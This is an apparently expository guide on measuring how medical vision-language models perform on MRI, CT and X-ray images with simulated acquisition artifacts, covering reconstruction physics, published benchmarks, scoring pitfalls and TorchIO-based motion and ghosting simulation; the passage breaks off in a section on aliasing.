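# Testing medical vision-language models with realistic MRI, CT and X-ray artifacts

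## How radiology images are made and what the models do with them

A medical vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes a medical image and some text, and either writes text or scores how well the given text fits the image. A doctor can give it a chest X-ray and ask whether the lungs show pneumonia, or ask for a full report. Developers mostly test these models on clean, selected images. Hospitals also produce many worse images, because patients move during a scan, radiographers keep the radiation dose low, or a hip implant blocks part of the beam. Acquisition artifacts are distortions that arise while a scanner measures or reconstructs the image.

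To test a model against such artifacts, researchers take images with known answers, reproduce the artifact on them and measure how much worse the model does. In one failure reported in *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a model found a lesion on a clean CT image of the liver but missed it once the image had the streaks typical of a scan with too few viewing angles. The lesion was still visible, and the model's confidence stayed about as high as before.

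### From measurement to picture

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) begins with a radio pulse that excites protons in the body. The protons then relax and give off radio waves of their own, and coils in the scanner record the total. From the total alone nobody could tell which part of the body sent what. The remedy, which Phair, Botnar and Prieto describe in *Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (2025), is a set of gradient coils that switch on and off during the scan, so that each sample records how strongly one spatial frequency is present in the image. A spatial frequency is a pattern of stripes with a certain direction and spacing. Wide stripes carry the broad areas of light and dark, narrow ones carry edges and texture. The grid of all these samples is k-space, and an inverse Fourier transform turns it into a picture by adding the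 stripe patterns together:

$$\rho(\mathbf r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf k} S(\mathbf k)\,e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf r}$$

Here $\rho(\mathbf r)$ is the image value at position $\mathbf r$, $S(\mathbf k)$ is the sample at spatial frequency $\mathbf k$, and $N$ is the number of samples, all of which contribute to every pixel.

In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray tube turns around the patient while detectors on the far side record the photons that get through; tissue absorbs or scatters the rest. The logarithm of the ratio of incoming to transmitted photons gives the total attenuation along each line. Each angle yields one projection, and the projections stacked in order of angle form the sinogram. *Sinogram Interpolation Inspired by Single-Image Super Resolution* gives 1,200 views over a full turn as a complete sinogram and 400 as an undersampled one, for a scanner with 896 detectors. Filtered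 back-projection, the traditional way to turn a sinogram into an image, sharpens each projection with a filter and then smears it across the slice along the angle of measurement. Structures appear where the smears from many angles reinforce each other. The image values are in Hounsfield units (HU), defined as $1000\,(\mu-\mu_{\text{water}})/\mu_{\text{water}}$ for a tissue with attenuation $\mu$, so water is 0 and air is about −1,000.

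A plain radiograph is a single X-ray projection, with no reconstruction. Rib, heart and lung tissue along the same X-ray path all appear in the same pixel. Turning the patient therefore changes which structures overlap, an effect that rotating the finished image cannot reproduce. Exposure is the amount of radiation that reaches the detector. Too little makes the image grainy, because the photon count at each pixel varies by chance, and too much can saturate the detector and erase detail in thin tissue.

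### How one error covers the whole picture

Suppose now that something goes wrong with the measurement. The inverse Fourier transform and filtered back-projection are both linear, and for a linear reconstruction $R$ the consequence fits on one line. If $p$ is the correct data and $n$ the error, then

$$R(p+n)=R(p)+R(n).$$

*Multi-stage deep learning artifact reduction for parallel-beam computed tomography* uses this decomposition for CT, treating the reconstructed image as the correct image plus a reconstruction of the measurement error. Reconstruction spreads each measurement across the slice, so it spreads the error too.

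In MRI, an error $\varepsilon$ in the single sample at $\mathbf k_0$ adds $(\varepsilon/N)\,e^{i\mathbf k_0\cdot\mathbf r}$ to every pixel, which is a wave of constant amplitude across the image. In *k-Space tutorial*, Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues (2008) simulated this kind of error, caused by an electrical spike, on a heart scan and got stripes over the whole picture. The location of the bad point sets the angle and spacing of the stripes, and its intensity sets how strong they are.

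Patient motion has a more complicated effect because the scanner usually fills k-space line by line, with microseconds between neighbouring samples on a line but a much longer wait between lines. A patient who moves during the scan is therefore in different positions for different lines. This makes the lines inconsistent with each other, and displaced copies of the body, known as ghosts, appear along the slower direction. If every second line is left out, the field of view halves and copies of the body overlap, which is called aliasing.

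In CT, a dead detector element gives a wrong reading at every angle, which produces a straight line in the sinogram and a ring in the reconstructed image (*Sparsity-based method for ring artifact elimination in computed tomography*). Scanning from too few angles produces streaks.

Generic corruptions alter the finished image, regardless of how it was made. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel by a separate random amount, blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, JPEG compression works on small blocks, and a brightness change applies the same rule to every pixel. None of them will produce the rings that can appear in CT or the faint second copy of the skull that can appear in MRI.

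Thermal noise in k-space is Gaussian and stays Gaussian through the inverse Fourier transform. *Evaluation of MRI Denoising Methods Using Unsupervised Learning* adds that it becomes Rician (a skewed distribution) when the scanner keeps only the magnitude of each pixel. Adding noise to a finished MRI image therefore imitates thermal noise fairly well, but blurring the image is a poor way to imitate head motion. In CT, according to *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction*, clinics now commonly use iterative reconstruction, which reduces noise but can blur edges and make tissue look unnaturally smooth. Many iterative methods are not linear, so a streak simulated with filtered back-projection may not look quite like one from a current scanner.

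### What the model gets

The models in these tests take finished images as input, with no access to k-space or sinograms. MedGemma, Google's open medical VLM, is typical. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes resizing each two-dimensional image to 896 × 896 pixels. For CT, the red, green and blue channels each hold a different window, which is a range of Hounsfield units (HU) stretched from black to white. The bone-and-lung window is 2,250 HU wide, the soft-tissue window 350 and the brain window 80. Noise of 20 HU takes up a quarter of the brain window but less than one percent of the bone-and-lung window, so the same scan can look ruined in the brain channel and nearly clean in the bone-and-lung channel.

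Public test sets also often contain only finished images, but a tester can still work backwards from them. *Automated Detection of Motion Artefacts in MR Imaging Using Decision Forests* imitates motion by transforming the image into k-space, altering the samples there and reconstructing the image.

### Models that match and models that write

Contrastive models match images to texts. The one that recurs in robustness tests is BiomedCLIP, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, trained on 15 million figures and captions from scientific articles. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector of numbers, $v$, and a text encoder turns a caption into another, $t$. Training raises the cosine similarity

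$$s=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

for captions that belong to the picture and lowers it for captions that don't. To get a diagnosis, the user writes one short sentence for each possibility ("a chest X-ray with pneumonia", "a normal chest X-ray") and takes the one with the highest similarity. Such a model has no way to object that a picture is unreadable. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, left BiomedCLIP out of that part of their test because it returns only a probability for each category.

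Generative models such as Microsoft's LLaVA-Med produce text. LLaVA-Med has a vision encoder, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a linear projection that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside words. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) trained it in two stages. They first adjusted only the projection, using 600,000 images with captions. They then adjusted the projection and the language model together, using conversations about 60,000 images. GPT-4 had written these conversations from the captions and related text, without access to the images. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, so its output for a ghosted scan was the same after the medical training as before, and only the projection and language model could learn to compensate for the ghosting.

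MedGemma has the same general design, with a language model of 4 or 27 billion parameters, but Sellergren and colleagues also retrained its encoder on millions of medical image–text pairs. The GPT and Gemini models are general-purpose systems that also accept medical images, and their developers do not publish the weights. Liu and colleagues tested 40 generative models of all these kinds, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both date from 2025 and have newer successors.

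### Tasks and scores

In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about an image. Closed questions call for a yes or no or a choice from a list of options, while open questions call for free text. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, built their main test from 1,500 CT, MRI and X-ray samples, 64% of them with open questions. Older systems answered even open questions by choosing among the answers in the training set. Sellergren and colleagues declined to compare MedGemma with such systems because picking from a limited vocabulary is a different task from writing an answer.

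For captioning, a model writes a short description of an image. For report generation, it writes the findings as a radiologist would, and sometimes also the impression, which is the radiologist's overall interpretation. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers all three tasks, and the material for them can differ widely. Its captions come from AMBOSS, a medical question bank that spans radiology, pathology, dermatology and endoscopy, while its reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays.

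Five scores come up constantly:

- Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly.
- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model calls diseased.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the model calls healthy.
- BLEU is the share of word sequences in the generated text that also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for brevity.
- ROUGE, in its basic form, runs the other way and gives the share of the reference text's words or word sequences that the generated text recovers.

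Accuracy alone can mislead. Cheng and colleagues used 100 healthy and 100 diseased cases for each type of scan, and found that Llama 3.2 labeled most of them diseased while MedGemma labeled most of them normal. On these cases, a model that always answers "diseased" would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and an accuracy of 50%. It would appear perfectly robust if judged by accuracy, because no artifact could lower that score. BLEU and ROUGE count matching words, so they can miss a single "no" that reverses the diagnosis.

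### From photographs to scanners

The method comes from tests on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, among them noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the photographs of the ImageNet collection, each at five levels of severity. They called the result ImageNet-C. Most robustness research at the time dealt with adversarial examples, where someone computes the small change to an image that will do the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the average case instead. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$, and a corruption $c$ from a set $C$, they defined corruption robustness as

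$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Tests with medical artifacts also use corruptions that aren't designed to fool a model, which is sensible because artifacts such as those from a patient's cough happen by accident. These tests also compare a model's performance on corrupted and clean images. In 2019, this comparison showed that errors on corrupted images had fallen from the older AlexNet network to the newer ResNet, but the extra error caused by corruption had hardly changed.

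Five years later, *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applied the scheme to 12 medical datasets, again with five severity levels. It tested image classifiers that did not use language. The rankings from photographs did not hold on medical images, so a model's performance on corrupted photographs is weak evidence of how it will perform on corrupted scans. ResNet-50 had made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet-C, but on the medical images corruption reduced its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) from 75.4% to 56.2%, while AlexNet's fell from 78.7% to 62.9%.

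MedMNIST-C tailors its corruptions to the type of image, such as air bubbles for pathology slides, but does very little of this for radiology. It applies the same corruptions to chest X-rays and abdominal CT: four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction, JPEG compression and pixelation. All of these act on the finished image. None of the 12 datasets contains MRI.

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) extended corruption testing to contrastive medical models. They objected to MedMNIST-C's low resolution and modality-specific corruptions, so they built MediMeta-C, which instead applies the same seven generic corruptions to every type of image. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) also uses MediMeta-C.

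MRI researchers had been simulating artifacts in k-space for years before VLM testers took up the approach in late 2025. *Simulated MRI Artifacts*, from 2022, used simulated artifacts to look for failures in machine-learning systems. Liu and colleagues explain that noise, blur and JPEG compression do not capture distortions such as motion in MRI. Cheng and colleagues add the clinical concern that an artifact can resemble disease or hide it. These are reasons to test with realistic artifacts, but they do not show that a scanner artifact lowers a model's accuracy more than plain blur does. Only a test that matches the two in strength can settle that.

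### The steps of a test

1. Choose images and questions. The images should be clean, the answers known, and the questions impossible to answer from the text alone.
2. Simulate the artifact, in k-space for MRI, in the sinogram for CT, or on the picture where the physics allows it.
3. Set its strength. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, tune each artifact until the image reaches a chosen similarity to the original. Liu and colleagues had three radiologists mark how much degradation still leaves a diagnosis possible.
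4. Score the model on the clean and the degraded images, with the same questions and prompts. The drop is the clean score minus the degraded one.
5. Interpret the drop, or the lack of one. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, weak cropping of brain scans raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3% relative to the originals, probably because it removed empty background.
6. Repair the model and test it again. Some methods retrain it on degraded images. Xu and colleagues instead correct the encoder's output while the model runs, with no retraining.

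## Choosing the test images and questions

A tester can reuse a published test set or build a new one. Five published sets are relevant here. MediMeta-C, by Imam and colleagues, is the oldest and uses only generic corruptions. The other four appeared between November 2025 and May 2026 and also simulate acquisition artifacts. They are the set by Cheng and colleagues, RobustMed-Bench by Xu and colleagues, MedQ-Deg by Liu and colleagues, and MedFM-Robust by Cui and colleagues.

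Most of the questions come from older public collections. SLAKE has open and closed questions about radiology images, OmniMedVQA and GMAI-MMBench cover many kinds of medical image, and MedXpertQA contains expert-level exam-style questions. Cui and colleagues also use captions from ROCOv2 and a task from MeCoVQA in which the model draws a box around a structure. Some of the images come from outside radiology, such as optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to show cross-sections of the retina.

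| Test set | Source | Size | Image types | Artifacts | Models | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediMeta-C, Imam and colleagues, 2025 | MediMeta classification sets | About 5,700 images, each in 35 corrupted versions | Chest X-ray, mammography, retinal photographs, OCT, blood cells | Motion blur, zoom blur, Gaussian noise, impulse noise, brightness, contrast, pixelation | Contrastive only, among them CLIP, MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP | 1 to 5 |
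| Cheng and colleagues, November 2025 | Public disease-detection sets | 200 images per type | Brain MRI, chest X-ray, OCT | Noise, motion, bias field, cropping, rotation | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two versions), Llama 3.2, MedGemma, BiomedCLIP | Weak, strong |
| RobustMed-Bench, Xu and colleagues, December 2025 | SLAKE, OmniMedVQA | 1,500 and 2,681 questions | CT, MRI, X-ray | CT: missing views, low dose. MRI: motion, aliasing, banding. X-ray: patient movement | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, InternVL3-9B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lingshu-7B | Several |
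| MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | OmniMedVQA, GMAI-MMBench, MedXpertQA | 24,894 questions | CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, skin, endoscopy, pathology | 18 types, from low-dose noise to blur | 40 generative models | L0 (clean), L1, L2 |
| MedFM-Robust, Cui and colleagues, May 2026 | OmniMedVQA, ROCOv2, MeCoVQA | Samples of 500 | Eight types | 12 generic, 28 specific to an image type | LLaVA-Med, MedGemma, MedGemma 1.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Levels 1 to 5 |

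These benchmarks contain less radiology material than their total sizes suggest. Of the 24,894 pairs in MedQ-Deg, 20,588 have a degraded image, and the other 4,306 are presumably the clean originals. Only 5,956 of the degraded pairs (29%) have an artifact specific to CT or MRI. None has an artifact specific to radiographs, which get general changes such as blur, noise and rotation of the finished image. MediMeta-C has no CT or MRI images. MedFM-Robust is the only one of the five with metal streaks in CT, and the only one with scatter and grid patterns in radiographs, but its 500 samples cover eight image types, with perhaps sixty samples for each.

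RobustMed-Bench has a similar problem. Its SLAKE part includes 343 MRI questions, about a third of them closed. But in Xu and colleagues' main results, every MRI accuracy for the unmodified model is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that they used only 61 closed questions. If so, the 6.6-point drop they report for patient motion corresponds to four questions.

The mix of questions can also change which model scores highest. In MedQ-Deg, 63% of the degraded pairs ask for a disease diagnosis, while basic science, diagnostic reasoning and treatment together make up 3%. Liu and colleagues report an average that weights six tasks equally, so those three count for half of it. On that average, GPT-5 scores 64.5% on degraded images and the open model InternVL3-78B scores 39.3%. If every question counts equally instead, InternVL3-78B leads by 68.6% to 64.3% at the most severe level of degradation.

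Each MedQ-Deg question also gets only three degradation types, picked at random from those that suit the image, so different artifacts fall on different questions. Across the 40 models, average accuracy on the clean images was about 65.5% for the questions that later got brightness or contrast changes, and about 59.6% for those that later got scanner or slide artifacts. To compare two artifacts, a tester should apply both to the same questions.

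Three of the five sets draw on OmniMedVQA. If they agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent collections.

### Which models the sets cover

The newest commercial models in the five sets are GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Three works from the second half of 2026 include newer models or new artifact tests, but none measures how a scanner artifact affects a clinical answer.

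*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.4 on brain MRI, changing the slice order and prompt wording but not the image quality. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* covers 16 open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, which rate the quality of MediMeta-C images from 1 to 5 but make no diagnosis. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) applies seven simulated MRI artifacts at five strengths to image encoders and measures how far their internal representations shift. None of these eight works reports how much image artifacts reduce the performance of GPT-5.4 or later commercial models.

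A newer version of a model may do worse than the one it replaces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was upgraded while Cheng and colleagues were running their experiment, so they tested both versions. The older one flagged 83% of brain scans with strong motion as poor in quality, and the newer one flagged 63%. A hospital that has tested one version of a model needs to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

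### Public questions or local scans

Public datasets are free, come with answers and allow comparison with earlier results. Their main drawback is that a model may have trained on them. Xu and colleagues point out that Lingshu-7B, an open medical model, trained on SLAKE data. It scored 75 on ROUGE for open questions about clean CT images, while the other four models scored between 35 and 49. When views were missing from the CT scan, Lingshu lost 15 points on open questions, the largest drop of the five models, but only 1.4 points on closed questions, tied for the smallest. Prior exposure may therefore make a model look more fragile or more robust, depending on the question format.

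A model can also use signs of where a public image came from to guess the diagnosis. The healthy and pneumonia X-rays used by Cheng and colleagues show children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 X-rays come from other public collections. A model could pick out many of the COVID-19 cases by body size or by the look of the film, without examining the lungs. An artifact that hid the lungs would then barely reduce its accuracy. The sources also don't record how many images come from each patient, so 200 images may represent fewer than 200 independent cases.

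Khoramfar and colleagues chose hospital scans partly to reduce the risk that a model had already been trained on them. They collected 4,091 slices from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma and half with a brain metastasis. The diagnoses came from laboratory examination of tissue removed in surgery, which is more reliable than a radiologist's reading of the same images. Two neuroradiologists also outlined every tumor. In an artifact test, these outlines would let the tester check whether a streak or ghost crosses the tumor.

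Their set is limited to scans from Siemens machines of one field strength, and its task is very hard. GPT-5.4 reached 72% on contrast-enhanced T1 images but only 52% on T2 images, about what guessing between the two tumors would give. When accuracy is already near chance, artifacts can hardly lower it. Cheng and colleagues based their main robustness comparison on the three best models for each task because the others scored around 50% on clean images. It is worth running a pilot on clean images first and replacing any task on which the models do no better than chance.

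A hospital deciding whether to use a model should prefer its own scans, even if it can prepare only a hundred or so. Those scans come from the machines and patients the model would be used with. Public questions are good enough for ranking models, provided the tester checks what is known about the models' training data.

### Finished pictures or raw scanner data

All five sets start from finished images. These have already lost information, so k-space data or sinograms computed from them are only approximate.

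CT scans mainly lose part of their range of values when saved as ordinary PNG files, which have 256 gray levels and usually show a single window. In the soft-tissue window, dense bone and metal implants both appear white. A sinogram computed from this image underestimates how much they absorb, so simulated low-dose noise will be too weak behind bone and simulated metal streaks will be too faint. DICOM files, which hospitals use to store scans, avoid this problem by keeping the full range of Hounsfield units.

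For MRI, a finished picture normally contains only the magnitude at each pixel. The Fourier transform of such a picture obeys

$$S(-\mathbf k)=S(\mathbf k)^{*},$$

where the star marks the complex conjugate. Half of the computed k-space is thus a mirror copy of the other half. In a real scan the signal also has a phase that varies across the body, which breaks the symmetry. The picture also merges the signals from the separate receiver coils, so nobody can use it to reproduce errors that arise when the scanner combines them. And a single slice can only move within its own plane. To simulate a patient who nods, the tester needs the whole volume, since nodding brings neighboring tissue into the slice.

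Raw data would solve these problems, but hospitals seldom keep it. It also rarely comes with questions and answers, so DICOM volumes are the sensible compromise for most tests. The tester should apply the artifact before choosing the window and resizing the image, then process the clean and degraded versions the same way.

### Questions that depend on the image

Some medical questions are answerable without the picture. If a question describes a patient's age, symptoms and blood results, a well-read model may name the disease from those alone. No artifact can change such an answer. Let $t$ be the share of questions that a model answers from the text, and $D_{\text{image}}$ its drop on the rest. The measured drop is then

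$$D_{\text{measured}}=(1-t)\,D_{\text{image}}.$$

With $t=0.4$, a real loss of 10 points is measured as 6. Two models with different values of $t$ may also appear to differ in robustness when they differ only in how well they guess from text.

Liu and colleagues asked three board-certified radiologists to review every degraded image with its question. The radiologists rejected a pair if the degradation had removed the features needed to answer the question, or if the text alone gave away the answer. They rejected about 8.3% of the pairs. The appendix to MedQ-Deg lists further grounds for rejection, such as a poor-quality original, a degradation that does not occur in that type of scan, and an L2 image that looks no different from the clean one. The 8.3% covers all these grounds, so the number of pairs rejected because of their text is unknown.

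Radiologists are also poorly placed to judge which questions a model can guess. A model may have learned that a certain phrase in the question usually goes with a certain answer, a pattern no human reader would notice. Running models without the image tests for this directly. With four options, a single correct answer means little, since guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. If the tester shuffles the options and repeats the run five times, a model that guesses at random gets all five right on about one question in a thousand. Testers should remove questions that several models answer correctly in all five runs, or at least score them separately. Models other than those under test are better for this step, because filtering with a tested model removes the questions it guesses well and puts it at a disadvantage.

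Shuffling matters because some models are very sensitive to the order of options. When Khoramfar and colleagues swapped the two diagnoses in the prompt and left the images unchanged, MedGemma-27B changed its answer for 68% of patients on T2 images, and GPT-5.4 did so for 11%. The order has to stay the same for the clean and degraded versions of each image, or part of the measured drop will come from the prompt.

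The opposite problem arises when the artifact destroys the evidence needed to answer the question. The correct response is then to report that the image is unreadable, so lower accuracy no longer counts against the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure accuracy only on weak artifacts, which leave the image interpretable. For strong artifacts, they count how often the model reports poor image quality. Liu and colleagues instead try to keep only questions that remain answerable at both artifact strengths.

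Models cannot decide which questions are still answerable. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice in which neuroradiologists had marked tumor or swelling, and told the models that they could answer "unsure". The models still named a specific tumor in up to 76% of cases. As a check, a neuroradiologist who did not know the diagnoses reviewed 30 of these reduced scans and recorded whether the remaining images were enough to make a diagnosis. The same check would suit images with artifacts. Readers who have already seen the clean version will tend to find the lesion in the degraded one, so they should see the degraded image first and have "can't tell" as an option.

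Filtering can shift the result. Liu and colleagues rejected L2 images that looked no different from the originals, which removed cases where the degradation probably had little effect and so raised the average drop. They also rejected images with no diagnostic content left, which lowered it. Neither rule is unreasonable, but a tester should report how many images each one removed. A question that fails the filter at one severity level should be removed at every level, so that each average covers the same questions.

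Questions also differ in how much detail they require. Xu and colleagues found that patient movement in X-rays barely affected some models, and suggest that the images still showed enough to identify an organ or the type of scan. Such questions are a poor test of whether a model would miss a small fracture. In MedQ-Deg, accuracy fell most for recognizing anatomy and least for treatment. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how fine the visual detail is in each task. But the models averaged only 20% on the treatment questions with degraded images, so they had little accuracy to lose.

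### Simulated or truly degraded images

Simulation gives every degraded image a clean version with the same patient, lesion and correct answer, so any difference in score is due to the artifact and to random variation in the model's output. A truly degraded scan usually has no clean version. Patients who cannot lie still may be sicker than those who can, so comparing blurred scans with sharp ones mixes the effects of blur and illness. However, real scans show what artifacts look like without any guesswork. They also often have several faults at once, whereas the simulated sets mostly apply one at a time.

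Liu and colleagues checked in two ways whether their simulated images resemble real ones. They first passed 2,000 simulated and 2,000 real degraded images through BiomedCLIP and plotted the features in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped heavily within each type of scan. They then compared how models ranked on simulated images with how they ranked on 2,000 questions about real degraded images, at mild and severe levels. Only a few models with adjacent ranks swapped places, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues conclude that MedQ-Deg scores are a reliable proxy for how models would rank in the clinic.

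For rankings that may well be right. A hospital, however, needs to know how much accuracy it will lose, and neither check answers that.

The overlap is the weaker evidence of the two. The plot comes from t-SNE, a method that reduces features with many dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbors together. The images group most clearly by type of scan, so clean X-rays might fall in the same cluster as blurred ones. If so, the overlap between simulated and real images would not be evidence about the degradation. Including clean images in the plot would have tested this. The features in the MedQ-Deg check also come from BiomedCLIP, and another model's encoder may react strongly to a difference that doesn't affect BiomedCLIP's features. Separation between clean and corrupted images in a t-SNE plot is not good evidence of realism either, because an unrealistic corruption can alter the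 features just as well. Imam and colleagues, however, took such separation as a sign that their corruptions were realistic.

A model's accuracy on degraded images is its clean accuracy minus its drop. In MedQ-Deg, clean accuracy ranges from 43% to 74% across the 40 models, a spread of 31 points, while the drop at L2 ranges from 3.1 to 8.6 points, a spread of less than 6. The models therefore rank in largely the same order on degraded images as on clean ones. If real artifacts lowered every model's accuracy by 20 points more than simulated ones do, the ranking would stay the same, but the benchmark would have badly underestimated the danger. Testing the size of the drop requires comparing the drops themselves, which for real images requires a clean version of each image.

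Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on real artifacts, using retinal photographs from DDR, a collection from 147 Chinese hospitals. They used 100 high-quality photographs, 100 that were degraded but readable, and 100 that ophthalmologists had marked as ungradable. Most models were less accurate on the degraded photographs than on the high-quality ones. MedGemma's accuracy fell the most, by 41% in relative terms. Simulated weak artifacts reduced accuracy by 3% to 10% overall on the other three image types.

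This could mean that real artifacts are much worse than simulated ones, but the design cannot establish that, because the good and degraded photographs show different eyes, and the disease and type of image differ from those in the simulated tests. The samples are also small. GPT-4o scored 73% on the good photographs, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 80%, so a difference of a few points between the groups could easily be chance. Retinal photographs also come from a camera and have no k-space or sinogram, so they cannot show whether simulations of head motion in MRI or missing views in CT are realistic.

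Better evidence would come from patients scanned twice. When someone moves during an MRI sequence, staff sometimes repeat it, and a hospital that keeps both versions has a real pair of scans, one with the artifact and one without. Volunteers can also lie still for one scan and move on cue in the next, since MRI involves no ionizing radiation. A second CT scan means a second dose, so for CT the tester would have to rely on medically necessary repeats or on a phantom, an object built to imitate the body. The tester can then simulate the artifact on the clean scan of each pair and compare the simulated and real drops in the model's score. Fifty pairs would not measure the real drop precisely, but they would probably be enough to reveal a large gap, such as a real drop of 20 points where the simulation predicts 4.

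## MRI: motion, ghosting, aliasing and bias fields

Cheng et al. and Liu et al. both made their artifacts with TorchIO, a free Python library. *TorchIO* (Pérez-García, Sparks and Ourselin, 2021) describes the library as a tool for preparing medical images and for augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of its images. Each function can be called with one line of code, but a tester who doesn't know what it does to k-space can easily get an artifact much stronger or weaker than intended.

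### Motion

When the body shifts by a vector $\mathbf d$, each k-space sample keeps its magnitude and gains a phase:

$$S_{\mathbf d}(\mathbf k)=e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf d}\,S(\mathbf k).$$

When the body shifts, the stripe patterns stay as strong as before but move to a new position. In an image with 256 lines, a shift of 5 pixels along the slow direction changes the phase by about 7° on the line next to the center of k-space, and by another 7° with each line further out. When the body turns, k-space turns by the same angle, so a rotation $Q$ replaces $S(\mathbf k)$ with $S(Q^{-1}\mathbf k)$.

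A patient who lay in the new position for the whole scan would only get a displaced picture. The artifact arises because the scanner combines lines from several positions. Let $M_j(\mathbf k)$ equal 1 for the lines recorded while the patient was in position $j$, and 0 for all others. The scanner then ends up with

$$S_{\text{motion}}(\mathbf k)=\sum_j M_j(\mathbf k)\,e^{-i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf d_j}\,S(Q_j^{-1}\mathbf k).$$

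To simulate this, the tester moves the clean image into each position and takes the Fourier transform of each version. The tester then copies the lines that correspond to each position into a single k-space, applies the inverse Fourier transform and keeps the magnitude.

TorchIO's *RandomMotion* follows a method of this kind that Shaw and colleagues published in 2019. For each axis, it draws a rotation angle from a range set by `degrees` and a shift from a range set by `translation`. Both parameters default to 10, which gives ranges of −10° to 10° and −10 to 10 mm. The number of movements is set by `num_transforms`, which defaults to 2.

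`RandomMotion` has no parameter for when the patient moves, although timing greatly affects the image. Suppose the scanner fills 256 lines in order from one edge of k-space to the other. If the patient moves after line 230, only some of the narrowest stripes come from the new position, and the brain keeps its shape with faint ripples near sharp edges. If the patient makes the same movement at line 128, half the data come from each position, and the split runs through the center of k-space, which carries the broad areas of light and dark. A GitHub user complained that the strength of `RandomMotion` seems to depend mostly on timing. A test with fixed settings for "weak" motion will therefore contain some images that look nearly clean and others that look bad. The library's non-random version, `Motion`, accepts the times directly and is the better choice for a test.

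Another user in that discussion warned that the function can shift the image relative to the original. This happens when the central lines come from a moved position. The shift does little harm if the question is whether the scan shows a tumor, but a box or outline drawn on the clean scan may no longer line up with the shifted image.

When TorchIO receives an ordinary picture as a bare array of pixels, it doesn't have the pixel size and treats each pixel as 1 mm wide. For a 230 mm field of view, a nominal shift of 10 mm is actually 4.5 mm on a 512-pixel picture and 18 mm on a 128-pixel one. If a test set mixes picture sizes, the tester should convert the shift for each size.

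### Ghosting

Breathing and pulse repeat, so they can disturb k-space lines at regular intervals. The simplest case is an image with $N$ lines in which something weakens every $P$-th line by a fraction $a$. A disturbance that repeats every $P$ lines is a sum of $P$ waves, and multiplying k-space by a wave shifts the picture. The result is

$$\rho'(y)=\rho(y)-\frac{a}{P}\sum_{q=0}^{P-1}\rho\!\left(y+\frac{qN}{P}\right),$$

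where $y$ is the position along the slow direction and anything that leaves the picture on one side comes back on the other.

If every 4th line of 256 is changed, $N/P$ is 64, so the ghosts lie 64 pixels apart. If the change halves those lines ($a=0.5$), the original keeps 87.5% of its brightness and each of the three ghosts has 12.5%, or one seventh as much. In general, a ghost is $a/(P-a)$ times as bright as the original. The minus sign means that a ghost darkens the tissue it crosses. Against the black background outside the head, it appears as a faint bright copy because taking the magnitude removes the sign.

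`RandomGhosting` weakens lines in this way. `num_ghosts` corresponds to $P$, `intensity` corresponds to $a$, and `axes` sets the direction. `RandomGhosting` restores a small central part of k-space, which makes the ghosts somewhat fainter than the formula predicts.

Ghosts from real movement look different. If every $P$-th line comes from a slightly shifted body, with image $\rho_{\mathbf d}$, the same algebra gives

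$$\rho'(y)=\rho(y)+\frac{1}{P}\sum_{q=0}^{P-1}\left[\rho_{\mathbf d}\!\left(y+\frac{qN}{P}\right)-\rho\!\left(y+\frac{qN}{P}\right)\right].$$

Each ghost is now the difference between two positions of the body. That difference is close to zero inside uniform tissue and large at edges, so small movements produce ghosts of outlines, whereas `RandomGhosting` produces ghosts of the whole head. Testers can simulate breathing ghosts with the motion formula by alternating between two positions.

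### Aliasing

If the scanner keeps only every $R$-th line, the image becomes

$$\rho'(y)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{q=0}^{R-1}\rho\!\left(y+\frac{qN}{R}\right).$$

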